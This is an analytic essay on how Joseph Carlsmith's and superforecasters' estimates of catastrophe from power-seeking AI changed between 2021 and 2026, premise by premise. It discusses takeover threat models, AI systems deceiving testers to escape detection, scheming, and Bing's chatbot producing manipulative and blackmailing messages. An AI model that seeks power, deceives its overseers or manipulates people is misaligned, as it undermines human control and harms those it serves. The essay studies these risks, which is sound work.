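# How stage-by-stage estimates of catastrophe from power-seeking AI changed between 2021 and 2026

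## The six-premise argument and its 2021 estimate

Existential risk from power-seeking AI is the possibility that AI systems will pursue goals their designers did not intend, take power from humanity in the process, and keep it. An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, such as extinction. A permanent loss of control over the future could also count, even if everyone survived. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joseph Carlsmith (2021) set out an argument for this risk in six premises, gave each a probability, and multiplied them to estimate about a 5% chance of such a catastrophe by 2070. He did the work at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, but described the views as personal, rough and unstable in the post announcing the draft, *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021). A year later he put the figure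 above 10%. Outside reviewers and professional forecasters have rated the same premises, so readers can compare estimates premise by premise and examine what changed them.

Money, computing power, information and continued operation help with almost any goal, so a system that plans well and understands its situation has a reason to seek them. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. Carlsmith gave a small example from OpenAI, which trained two teams of simulated players at hide and seek. The hiders were rewarded only for staying out of sight, yet they learned to seize blocks and ramps and lock them in place. He contrasted the danger with ordinary accidents such as plane crashes, because a capable agent with the wrong goal would work against the people who tried to correct it.

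Carlsmith treated instrumental convergence as an empirical claim that could turn out false. For example, a system that runs an electrical grid might wrongly favour one town over another without ever considering a plan that would give it more control.

### APS systems

The argument concerns a particular kind of AI, which Carlsmith called an APS system, for advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness.

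Advanced capability means that a system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. A system that could do a leading laboratory's work better than the best scientists would qualify, even if it were useless at everything else. A qualifying system could also consist of many smaller systems working together. Carlsmith deliberately set this threshold below "superintelligence", and accepted that some systems that met it would be too weak to pose much of a threat.

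A system does agentic planning if it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. A person arranging a trip from New York to San Francisco does this, and so does AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, but a thermostat does not. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could write a business plan on request, but it would count as an agentic planner only if it used plans to choose its own outputs in pursuit of an objective.

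A system has strategic awareness if the models it plans with are broad and accurate enough to represent the effects of gaining or losing power over people and the real world. Such a system could work out, about as well as a human, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because it models only the Go board. In 2021 Carlsmith judged that existing AI systems lacked agentic planning, strategic awareness or both.

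These definitions do not use utility functions. Much earlier writing on AI risk had pictured an advanced AI as a maximiser, an agent that scores every possible outcome on a single scale and always takes the action with the highest expected score. Carlsmith wanted to avoid relying on that picture and to address objections that critics such as Rohin Shah, Eric Drexler and Ben Garfinkel had raised since machine learning came to dominate the field. On his account, an APS system only has to behave enough like a planner that treating it as one gives good predictions, which is the standard people already apply to one another. It need not contain an explicit objective function or plan all the time, and its goals need not be simple, long-term or the same in all circumstances. The argument therefore does not depend on trained neural networks being tidy maximisers. However, the looser definitions are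 also vaguer, and Carlsmith named confusion about agency and planning as one of the most likely ways the argument could mislead.

### The premises and the multiplication

The third premise uses two more terms. Misaligned behaviour is unintended behaviour that comes from a problem with a system's objectives rather than its competence. For example, an employee who steals from the company is misaligned, while one who gives a poor presentation is just bad at the job. A system is "practically PS-aligned" (PS stands for power-seeking) if it never seeks power in misaligned ways on any input it actually receives, even if it could do so in situations that never arise.

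| Premise | Claim, assuming the premises above it | 2021 figure | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | By 2070 it becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | It is much harder to build APS systems that would be practically PS-aligned than to build misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
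| High-impact failures | Some deployed APS systems seek power in misaligned ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment | Some of this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The argument is conjunctive, meaning that its conclusion needs every premise to be true. Each figure after the first is a conditional probability, the probability that a premise is true if all the earlier ones are. The 65% for High-impact failures, for example, is Carlsmith's estimate of how likely such failures would be in a world where people can build APS systems, badly want to, and find safe ones much harder to make than tempting unsafe ones. His unconditional probability for such failures is far lower, at 13.5% (the table's fourth row).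 Multiplying the figures is valid only if each is conditional on the earlier premises, but the premises do not have to be independent of one another.

In an appendix to the report, Carlsmith restated the argument in three premises and dropped Incentives as a separate step. His figure for the alignment premise fell from 40% to 35% because it no longer assumed strong incentives, without which fewer people would find a misaligned system attractive to deploy. The shorter version, 65% × 35% × 20%, also comes to about 5%. He had tried to keep his numbers consistent across the versions, so the agreement adds no independent evidence for the estimate.

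Dividing the total by one premise's probability gives what the total would be if that premise were certain and the other five figures stayed the same. If APS systems were certain to arrive by 2070, the total would be about 8%. If either Alignment difficulty or Disempowerment were certain instead, it would be about 13%.

### Reasons for the six figures

For Timelines, Carlsmith relied on other people's forecasts. In a model by his colleague Ajeya Cotra, which extrapolated trends in machine learning and used the human brain as a reference point, the probability of "transformative" AI by 2070 was more than 65%. On the public forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for the first artificial general intelligence was 2038. In a survey of AI experts a few years earlier, the median probability that machines would beat human workers at every task by 2066 was either more than 30% or more than 50%,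 depending on how the question was asked. Carlsmith put little weight on the exact survey numbers because the experts' answers were inconsistent.

The 80% for Incentives rests mainly on the usefulness of planning and a broad understanding of events. Running a company or a research programme seems to require both, so people will want systems that have them. Carlsmith also counted as incentives the cases where nobody wants these properties for their own sake. If the cheapest way to make tables is from flammable wood, he wrote, then there is an incentive to make flammable tables. The remaining 20% covers the chance that collections of specialised tools will do the work instead. He thought past claims of the form "humans do this task by planning, so machines must too" had a poor record.

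Carlsmith found the difficulty of alignment harder to estimate. He expected it to be very hard to build an APS system that would not seek power in any physically possible situation, at least with methods like current machine learning. With these methods, developers select for good measured behaviour without directly controlling or understanding a system's objectives. But practical PS-alignment is a weaker property, and developers can also limit what a system is able to do and where they use it. Carlsmith thought that training heavily against visible power-seeking might help a lot. He expected ordinary testing to expose many problems unless a system actively deceived its testers. He thought such deception was possible but fairly specific, since the system would have to care about being deployed and then escape detection. He weighed these considerations against competition, carelessness and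 error among developers, and estimated the premise's probability at 40%.

Carlsmith gave High-impact failures 65% because, if the first three premises hold, people are probably building dangerous systems that someone will be tempted to use. The threshold of $1 trillion in damage is roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. His main reason for doubt was that smaller accidents, or "warning shots", would probably come first and give people time and motive to respond. He had a similar hope about Disempowerment, which he put at 40%, since damage on the scale of several hurricanes is still very far from the end of human control. However, he thought a world that had already let things go that wrong would be in a dire position. He spent little time on Catastrophe and gave it 95%.

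### What the 5% means

The result is a credence, a person's subjective probability that a claim is true. There is no record of similar civilisations from which to count how often such a catastrophe happens. Someone with a credence of 5% thinks the claim is about as likely as drawing the one marked ball from a bag of twenty. Whether or not a catastrophe happens by 2070, the outcome would not prove that number right or wrong. Carlsmith published figures anyway because he thought a phrase such as "significant risk" was less informative and made disagreement harder to locate.

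He asked readers to treat the numbers as very tentative, for several reasons. The premises are too loosely worded for a prediction market, and two people who give different figures for "strong incentives" may mean different things by it. The whole story seemed to him "a very specific way things could go", and he expected forecasts of that type to be wrong in general. Most of the people he discussed the subject with were friends and colleagues who already worried about it. He also acknowledged the objection that multiplying the probabilities of many steps biases the result.

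Carlsmith described his estimate as a lower bound, even for catastrophes from power-seeking AI alone, because it covers only those in which all six premises are true. A catastrophe could also happen if, for instance, someone built a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, or a system that fell short of the APS definition still sought power. He said he would add perhaps one or two percentage points for such cases.

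When Carlsmith replaced his figures with the lowest and then the highest he found reasonable, the total ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%. A range this wide doesn't require extreme probabilities for any single premise, since six premises at 32% each multiply to about 0.1%, and six at 86% each multiply to about 40%. His central estimate also moved between roughly 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. A later change from 5% to 10%, by him or anyone using the same method, is therefore small compared with the uncertainty he admitted at the start, and the reasons given for it deserve more attention than its size.

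Carlsmith chose 2070 as the estimate's end date so that he and many of his readers, or their children, could expect to live to see the claims confirmed or falsified. He repeated this reason to a student audience in March 2022, in a talk published as *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*. The main arguments do not depend on that year, and a later date would give a higher probability.

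GPT-3 appeared in 2020, and Carlsmith used it for several of his examples. He made the report public in April 2021 and had published a revision by May 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, so neither can explain that revision.

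## Why Carlsmith raised his estimate from 5% to above 10%

Carlsmith told a student audience in March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, that his estimate was by then above 10%. In May 2022 he added notes with that figure to the report. In an essay a year later, he explained that he had worked out what 5% implied about a world in which APS systems exist, and found that he did not believe it. He did not attribute the change to AI progressing faster than he had expected.

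### From April 2021 to May 2022

Commenters on the post announcing the draft objected to the 5% estimate. Rob Bensinger, who thought the danger far greater, pointed out that it implied 95% confidence that there would be no catastrophe, which seemed high to him. He asked what the world would have to look like for the estimate to be higher. Carlsmith answered that he was "open to 5% being too low", and also to its being too high, but he did not think the strangeness of being so confident counted for much without examining the arguments for the particular danger. He gave the example of Bob, who has been wrong in 99 of his last 100 predictions. It is sensible to give Bob's next prediction a low probability, even though he may be right and the world would look the same beforehand if he were.

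Carlsmith also told Bensinger that he would raise his figure if the reasons for doubt in his report turned out weaker than he thought, for example if specialised tools could not replace APS systems or if training did not easily remove power-seeking behaviour. He would also move towards a higher estimate if it came from a body of experts as established as climate scientists, with models as good as theirs, or from people with a record of predicting such catastrophes decades ahead. Neither group existed when he revised his figure.

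When another reader asked where the investigation had changed his mind, Carlsmith replied that he had become more aware of how many jobs AI could do without agentic planning or strategic awareness. That is a reason to assign Incentives a lower probability, so at this stage he had been growing less worried about at least one premise.

By March 2022 Carlsmith had reversed direction. In his talk he presented the six figures as those of April 2021 and said he had since raised them, "especially for premises two through five" (Incentives, Alignment difficulty, High-impact failures and Disempowerment). He did not single out Timelines, the obvious premise to raise if the speed of AI progress had surprised him, though "especially" allows for some increase there too.

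He offered no new figures because he had not yet settled on any. He also suspected that the form of the argument was pulling the total down. People hesitate to call any premise nearly certain, so each extra premise lowers the product, and the number of premises is arbitrary. His report's reviewers had given estimates ranging from very low to 70% or 80% by 2070, and he said while taking questions that he was "hazily incorporating" that disagreement into his own view.

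His estimate also still varied with his mood, now reaching 40% or more. In 2021 it had varied up to only about 10%, and 40% was the result of combining his highest figures for every premise. He may have confused the two in a spoken answer. If he did mean 40%, the top of the range had risen along with his central estimate.

In May 2022, Carlsmith added brief notes to the abstract, the introduction and the start of the chapter on probabilities to say that his estimate had risen to above 10%. He gave no reason and left the six original figures unchanged. *Power-Seeking AI and Existential Risk*, a digest that began as a course project and that Stephen McAleese later re-edited, covers the increase in a single sentence. A reader who sees the two figures without an explanation, and knows how fast language models improved in those years, can easily assume the wrong reason for the increase.

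### The 92% calculation

Carlsmith explained the increase in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, a May 2023 essay about people who grow more worried each time a more capable model comes out, even though they expected such models. He thought many of them were making a mistake, and he used his own 5% estimate as an example. He wrote that he had realised fairly soon after releasing the report that the number was too low.

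In the report, Carlsmith had given a 65% probability to APS systems becoming feasible by 2070, and every catastrophe covered by his 5% estimate requires them. Those figures imply a risk of about 8% (5% divided by 65%) if such systems arrive. Someone who holds both figures should therefore expect, on learning that the systems are here, to be about 92% confident that humanity will avoid this kind of catastrophe. Carlsmith tried to imagine being in that position, faced with a machine better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, or with billions of such machines. He expected to be very scared, more than an 8% risk would warrant.

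Bensinger had made a similar point about the 95%, and Carlsmith had not found it forceful on its own. But the 95% includes the 35% of cases in which APS systems pose no danger because nobody can build them by 2070. If the systems can be built, confidence in avoiding catastrophe has to rest on reasons to think that people will not want them, or will manage to align or contain them. Carlsmith did not trust those reasons enough to be 92% confident that catastrophe would be avoided in those cases.

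To show how such a gap can arise, Carlsmith imagined a person who is 80% sure that a future model, GPT-6, will be "scary smart". Before seeing the model, this person puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% if it is that capable and 10% if it is not, which averages to 18%. If they then saw that the model was that capable, they would raise the 20% to 50%. If they had used 50% from the start, their overall estimate would have been 42%. Their estimate was low because they had only faintly imagined abilities they already thought the model would probably have.

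This reasoning relies on a reaction the person has not yet had, a problem Carlsmith raised himself. Someone with a phobia of flying knows that a crash will seem more likely once they are on board, but should not raise their estimate now for that reason. He thought his own case was different because his future self would have much more information, and because it is hard to grasp what a word like "superintelligence" means before encountering it. He also accepted that the reasoning applies in reverse, so if his future self met an advanced system and felt calm, his present self was probably missing something.

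These are reasonable grounds, but the evidence is thin. In 2021 nobody had encountered an APS system as Carlsmith defined it, so he was relying on a prediction of how he would feel if he did. Most of the people he discussed the subject with were also already worried about it.

The calculation shows that the 8% conflicts with the fear Carlsmith anticipated, but not which of the two he should revise. Someone else could have kept the 8% and resolved to be calmer. The calculation also doesn't produce a new estimate, since "more than 8%" could mean 9% or 40%. If Timelines stayed at 65%, a total above 10% implies a risk above 15% once APS systems are feasible, or less than 85% confidence of safety.

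Carlsmith allowed that new evidence might have played a part. He said that someone reasoning consistently in 2021 should have thought a doubling less than 50% likely, and he asked whether he had learned enough since then to justify one. He answered "Maybe", then offered the simpler explanation that he had just been wrong.

He was also writing at least fourteen months after the change, in an essay for which he needed an example of this mistake. In March 2022, he had discussed four separate premises, the number of premises and reviewers' opinions, but had not mentioned the 92%. Both accounts can be true, because raising the estimate of risk given APS systems requires raising the probability of at least one of the later premises. He did not name a new AI system or result as the cause in either account.

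Carlsmith had raised his estimate by March 2022, before ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, but AI progress did later make him more worried. In the same essay, he described his worry growing during the six months or so before May 2023. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot had produced deceptive and manipulative messages and even blackmail. Google had gone into a "Code Red" over AI, and people were building autonomous agents such as Auto-GPT out of language models. He attributed the added worry to his gut and gave no new estimate to reflect it. He wrote that the progress was not very surprising given his explicit beliefs, because he had already expected language models to improve fast.

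### Which premises must have moved

The 2021 figures limit how much raising any one premise's probability could have increased the total. In each row below, only the named premises differ from those figures.

| Change to the 2021 figures | Product |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1% |
| Timelines at 100% | 7.9% |
| Timelines and Incentives both at 100% | 9.9% |
| Alignment difficulty alone up from 40% to 78% | 10.0% |
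| Disempowerment alone up from 40% to 78% | 10.0% |
| Incentives, Alignment difficulty, High-impact failures and Disempowerment each up by ten points | 10.4% |

Setting Timelines to 100%, as Carlsmith did when he imagined facing an APS system, gives a product of 7.9%, the counterpart of the 92%. Setting Incentives to 100% as well raises the product only to 9.9%, so a product above 10% requires a higher figure for at least one of the last four premises. Catastrophe was already at 95%, so raising it could push the total over 10% only if the first two premises were almost certain. In any realistic version, much of the increase came from Alignment difficulty, High-impact failures or Disempowerment.

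Faster progress could still have contributed indirectly. When Carlsmith gave Alignment difficulty 40%, he remarked that 50 years is a long time to make progress on the problem. Someone who came to expect APS systems in the 2030s would expect much less time for that progress, and might raise the probability of that premise. But the total would then rise because alignment looked harder. If the last four premises kept their 2021 figures, the total would stay below 10% however soon the systems arrived.

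The last row of the table shows that adding ten percentage points to each of the four premises Carlsmith singled out in March 2022 doubles the total. Ten points is a small change for estimates this rough. If only one premise had moved, it would have had to be Alignment difficulty or Disempowerment, and its probability would have had to almost double. Carlsmith described no such striking change of mind about a central part of the argument, so small increases in several premises fit his remarks better. The ten-point row is only an illustration. He gave no revised figure for any single premise in the talk, the notes of May 2022 or the essay of 2023, so readers cannot tell which one rose most.

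He may also have stopped calculating his overall figure by multiplying the probabilities of the six premises. The limits in the table apply only if "above 10%" is the probability that all six premises are true, and his notes are ambiguous on this. In the introduction he applied the new figure to scenarios in which all six hold, but in the chapter on probabilities he called it his "current overall probability" of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, which also includes catastrophes that do not fit the premises.

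In his talk, Carlsmith said that his probabilities for the premises had changed, and when someone asked about all six, he put his credence in all of them being true above 10%. This counts against the possibility that his overall estimate rose only because he gave more weight to catastrophes in which some premises are false. He had originally added one or two percentage points for such cases, and in his reply to Bensinger he said only that he did not think they made up more than about half of the risk. If they made up half, the overall estimate would be 10% even if the product of the premises' probabilities were still 5%.

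Even so, Carlsmith may well have reached his overall judgement first. His 2023 explanation uses two quantities, the chance that APS systems arrive and the chance of catastrophe if they do. This two-premise argument is even shorter than the three-premise version in the report's appendix, and it avoids the downward pull he worried about in the talk.

In 2021, replying to a reader who disliked the method, Carlsmith predicted that people who rejected his total would mostly turn out to reject particular premises, and he thought it more productive to argue about those. When he later rejected the total himself, the reason he published concerned the total rather than a particular premise. The new estimate may be better, but it lacks the main advantage he had claimed for separate figures, which was that other people could see where they disagreed with him.

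### His figures since 2022

On 22 March 2023, about a week after the release of GPT-4, Carlsmith announced an abridged version of the report in *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. In the conclusion, which he quoted in the announcement, he put the risk at "greater than 10%", as he had a year earlier. His wording had become a little stronger, from "disturbingly substantive" in 2021 to "disturbingly high". He gave the likelihood of the argument's steps in words, calling it more likely than not that powerful AI agents would become feasible in his lifetime, and "quite plausible" that it would be difficult to keep them from seeking power.

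Carlsmith wrote the abridged version for *Essays on Longtermism*, a collection edited by Jacob Barrett, Hilary Greaves and David Thorstad. Oxford University Press published the book on 2 September 2025, two and a half years after the announcement, so the publication date is a poor guide to when he formed the estimate.

On 3 November 2025 Carlsmith published *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, about his move to the company that makes the Claude models. In it he gave a "double-digit" probability that the technology such companies are building will destroy the entire future of the human species. He gave no date by which this would happen and did not mention the six premises.

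| Date | His figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | About 5% | All six premises true by 2070 |
| March 2022 | Above 10% | All six premises true by 2070 |
| May 2022 | Above 10% | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 |
| March 2023 | Above 10% | AI permanently disempowers humanity within his lifetime |
| November 2025 | "Double-digit" | AI destroys humanity's future, with no date |

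The first four questions are close enough to compare because Carlsmith expected to live to 2070 and thought permanent disempowerment was almost certain to be an existential catastrophe. The figure for 2025 is for a broader question, which also includes catastrophes after 2070. In his 2023 report on scheming, Carlsmith gives a probability that AI systems would fake good behaviour during training in order to gain power later, but that estimate does not belong in the series because it is for a separate question.

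Only the first entry is a single number. "Above 10%" could mean 11% or 60%, and "double-digit" could mean anything from 10% to 99%. Carlsmith's estimate could have risen severalfold since March 2022, or fallen most of the way back to 10%, and all of these statements would still be true. The series therefore establishes only one increase, made by March 2022, and is too imprecise to determine whether ChatGPT, GPT-4 or any later system changed his estimate.

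Carlsmith reported in his November 2025 essay that he had become even more pessimistic, though he put no number on the change. The cause was his work over much of the previous year writing up what he saw as the most promising plan for making superintelligent AI safe. As he described it, the plan is either to get lucky and find that the problem doesn't need rapid scientific advances, or to have less capable AI systems make those advances in time. He did not think anyone could count on the luck. People would be less and less able to check the AI systems' research, and some of the systems might be working against the people who relied on them. Developers would also be under heavy commercial and geopolitical pressure, and they could not learn by trial and error from the failures that mattered most.

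Of the six premises, this bears most directly on Alignment difficulty, although superintelligence requires greater capabilities than the 2021 definition of APS systems does. As with the 92%, Carlsmith said he had become more worried by thinking a position through in detail, and he did not cite a new experimental result.

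## Superforecasters who rated the premises before and after ChatGPT

Carlsmith gave no revised figures for the separate premises, but a group of superforecasters, people chosen for their unusually accurate forecasts on questions whose answers are now known, rated them twice. The first round was in autumn 2022 and the second in May 2023, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Between rounds, the group's medians rose for Timelines, Incentives and Alignment difficulty, and fell for High-impact failures, Disempowerment and Catastrophe.

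### How Good Judgment collected the forecasts

Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters to make predictions for clients, ran the project. The FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, initiated it in 2022. After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's employer, took over and paid for the review of his report under a $231,000 contract. Most of the reviewers still disagreed with him.

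Between August and October 2022, 21 superforecasters, ten of them with expertise in AI, read the report and independently gave a probability for each premise. They answered nearly the same survey as the report's earlier reviewers, with an extra question about whether splitting the argument into many steps had lowered their totals. Good Judgment then moved the questions to a shared platform, where 12 colleagues joined them and the superforecasters could challenge one another and change their answers. In spring 2023, Good Judgment reopened the questions for a last round of changes. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023) presented the results that October, along with each original reviewer's figures.

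In 2022, the reviewers' answers ranged from 5% to 91.5% for Timelines and from 0.001% to 100% for High-impact failures. Eighteen of the 21 reviewers gave a single number for the whole argument. These numbers ranged from zero to 15%, and five were at or above Carlsmith's original 5%. Another reviewer answered "20% or around 0%".

Reviewers with and without AI expertise gave similar totals but rated some of the premises differently. Those with expertise thought AI would be harder to align, with a median of 65% for Alignment difficulty against 40% for the others. They also thought misaligned systems were less likely to do a trillion dollars of damage, with a median of 13.5% for High-impact failures against 40%. With only about ten people in each group, these differences could easily be due to chance.

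### The medians in 2022 and 2023

| | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, autumn 2022 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of the six figures | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
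| Overall estimate | About 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

Between the two rounds, the product of the superforecasters' medians fell by about three quarters, while the median of their overall estimates roughly tripled (last two rows). Both totals were very low in both rounds. Any claim from this project that ChatGPT raised or lowered their estimates of the risk therefore depends on which measure is used.

The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of ChatGPT. Between the two rounds, new models came out, the superforecasters discussed the questions as a team, and 12 new people joined, who could make up more than a third of the final group. The May figures are medians of each person's latest forecast, so they may include older answers from people who did not return for the final round. A cleaner test would compare the original reviewers' answers just before ChatGPT with their answers in May, after the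 team had already discussed the questions.

The new models plausibly explain the rise in Timelines, since people who had just watched GPT-4 pass professional exams had reason to expect capable systems sooner. They don't explain well why the median for Catastrophe nearly halved, because that premise already assumes disempowerment, and a better chatbot provides little evidence about whether disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Discussion or the change of membership probably caused most of that fall, and if so, either could also have changed the estimates for the other premises.

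Such a swing is easy to understand from the 2022 answers, in which nine reviewers put Catastrophe at 95% or higher, eight put it at 20% or lower, and only four fell in between. When a group is this divided, a few people joining or changing sides can move the median most of the way from one side to the other. The median of 40% therefore poorly describes what a typical superforecaster thought about the premise.

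### Where the superforecasters and Carlsmith disagreed

By May 2023 the superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith had been in 2021 about the first half of the argument. Their medians for Timelines, Incentives and Alignment difficulty multiply to 42%, twice his 21%.

For the last three premises (High-impact failures, Disempowerment and Catastrophe), the superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.5%, while Carlsmith's estimates multiply to 25%. This fifty-fold difference is why their total is so much lower than his. Combining their figures for the first three premises with his for the last three gives about 10%, close to the bottom of the range he had adopted by March 2022.

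The superforecasters and Carlsmith differ mainly at the Disempowerment stage, where Carlsmith's figure was 40% and the superforecasters' median was 5%. Multiplying the superforecasters' medians for the stages up to and including High-impact failures gives a probability of about 10% that misaligned, power-seeking AI systems will do more than $1 trillion of damage by 2070. Carlsmith's figures give 13.5%. These results are practically the same, given how rough such numbers are, although the superforecasters expected more misaligned systems and fewer disasters from each.

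Which side is right therefore depends mainly on what people would do after a very costly failure. Someone who estimates 5% has to believe that governments and companies would nearly always contain the systems responsible, even though by assumption those systems were hard to align and had already caused enormous harm. That could be right, since people might shut down or restrict the systems, and the damage might come from many unconnected failures that never add up to a takeover. By 2023, no disaster of this size had occurred, so forecasters had no past cases from which to estimate how often containment works.

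Disagreement about Catastrophe matters less for anyone interested in whether AI will take over. Someone could accept all of Carlsmith's predictions and still give Catastrophe a low probability, for example because they thought AI systems might run the world well. Without that premise, the superforecasters' medians imply a 0.5% chance of permanent disempowerment by 2070, about a tenth of the 5.4% that Carlsmith's figures imply.

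Dividing the superforecasters' overall 1% by their 80% for Timelines gives a risk of a little over 1% if people can build APS systems by 2070, or almost 99% confidence of safety. The same calculation gave Carlsmith 92%, which he found hard to believe and which led him to doubt his own 5%. The superforecasters may have imagined a world with APS systems less vividly, or they may have had more trust in people's ability to respond.

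### Why the superforecasters' totals differ

In May 2023 the median overall estimate was 1%, about five times the 0.2% that results from multiplying the medians for each premise. These figures can differ even if everyone multiplied correctly. Suppose three people rate an argument with two premises. The first gives 10% and 90%, the second 90% and 10%, and the third 10% and 10%. Their overall estimates are 9%, 9% and 1%, so the median is 9%. But the median for each premise is 10%, and multiplying those medians gives 1%. The product of the medians can also be higher than the median overall estimate, as in autumn 2022, when it was three times as high.

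Of the 18 numerical totals from 2022, 13 are close to the product of that person's own six answers, but some of the others are far from it. One AI expert gave an overall estimate of 15%, although the six answers multiply to 0.4%. Another gave 5%, although the answers multiply to less than 0.01%. In both cases the overall estimate is the same as the answer for Disempowerment. These two reviewers may have answered the later questions with the total probability of each outcome instead of its probability given the earlier premises. If so, their figures for the later premises are too low as conditional probabilities, and they lowered the group's medians for those premises.

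The direct estimate of 1% probably better summarizes what the group believed about the whole argument, because each person's estimate reflected their own view of how the premises fit together. The separate medians are still useful for finding disagreements.

In a second part of the project, the superforecasters answered a broader question about artificial general intelligence (AGI). They gave a median probability of 6% that, if AGI exists by 2070, loss of control over it would lead to extinction or drastically curtail humanity's potential by 2200. They put the probability of AGI at 12% by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. Multiplying 40% by 6% gives a 2.4% chance that AGI arrives by 2070 and catastrophe follows by 2200.

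This is higher than the 1% for Carlsmith's argument, but the two estimates are compatible because the broader question covers 130 more years and can count a catastrophe even if one of the six premises is false. The superforecasters' low figure for 2070 may therefore reflect an expectation that any takeover would come later, as well as confidence that none will come. Their estimates of 40% for AGI and 80% for APS systems by 2070 are harder to reconcile. The APS figure should be higher, because an APS system needs to excel in only one powerful field, but Carlsmith questioned whether the difference in definitions could justify so large a gap.

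### Carlsmith's response

Carlsmith wrote that he had moved somewhat, but not heavily, towards the superforecasters, and he gave no new number. He compared the group's 1% with the 5% from his original report. By then his own estimate had been above 10% for at least a year and a half, so it was at least ten times the group's.

He gave several reasons for not moving further. The arguments in the written reviews had not changed his mind much, and he was unsure how far to defer to forecasters' bare numbers on long-term questions, where they have less of a track record. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people rated the risk lower than he did. He considered the Catastrophe premise largely a question of philosophy and ethics, on which forecasting skill gave nobody special authority.

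The last of these reasons is persuasive, but it covers only one premise. The first reason has a weakness, as Carlsmith himself pointed out, because much of the disagreement may be about how to weigh considerations that everyone already knows, and good forecasters may be better at weighing them than at explaining how they do it. If so, a person who waits to be convinced by their written arguments will learn too little from their forecasts.

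Carlsmith shifted his view because high numbers from the superforecasters would have made him more confident in it, or more worried, so to be consistent he had to become at least a little less worried when their numbers were low. The size of the change depends on how surprising the result was. He had not written down a prediction beforehand, but he thought he would have expected the superforecasters' estimates to be lower than his, which would make the required change small. He said he had also become more sceptical of his own judgement because financial markets did not generally seem to reflect an expectation that AI would cause explosive economic growth, and academic economists did not generally seem to expect it either.

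In a separate forecasting tournament in 2022, superforecasters again gave lower figures for AI risk than specialists did. Carlsmith described the superforecasters as having engaged with the arguments in some depth. A participant replied to him that most had not, and that the participant's own group had barely argued at all.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the tournament, gave a smaller group more opportunity to argue in April and May 2023, while Good Judgment's superforecasters were finishing their work. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it discussed their disagreement at length, but neither group changed its views much. They were closer when asked about the next thousand years, with the sceptics giving a median of 30%, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would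 cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. This fits the superforecasters' higher figure for 2200. Part of the apparent disagreement about whether AI is dangerous is about how soon it will be, and a deadline of 2070 magnifies that disagreement.

### How accurate superforecasters have been about AI

Carlsmith had doubts about how well a good record on short-term questions predicts accuracy on long-term ones. The Forecasting Research Institute has since partly tested this using the 2022 tournament of 169 superforecasters and specialists. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares them with the participants' predictions.

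Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to the result that occurred on three tests of language models and the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students in which AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| Result | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
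| MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters overestimated progress on clean energy, so they were not simply expecting too little of technology in general. For instance, they predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, when it actually cost $7.50. Over all 38 questions, they were about as accurate as the specialists. Individual members of both groups did no better than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The group's median did considerably better than its individual members, which supports Good Judgment's use of medians.

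The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between tournament participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk, including risk from AI. The tournament therefore does not support the inference that people who underestimated AI also underestimated its danger. The result removes one argument for trusting the superforecasters' low figures, that people with better records had arrived at them, but it does not support higher figures either. The test is weak because it compares accuracy on 38 short-term questions about several subjects with predictions that run to 2100.

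The underestimates concern how fast AI improves, which directly affects only one of the six premises, Timelines. The superforecasters in Good Judgment's project already put that premise at 80%. Raising it to 100%, with the others unchanged, would lift their overall estimate from 1% to about 1.25%. Faster progress would also leave less time to solve alignment, but a forecaster who thinks people would contain a dangerous system in 95% of cases can accept all of these surprising test scores and still give a total near 1%.

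### Forecasts in 2026

*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a median probability of 1% that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that AGI exists, rising to 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100. For the five AI specialists who answered, the figures were 9%, 46% and 87%.

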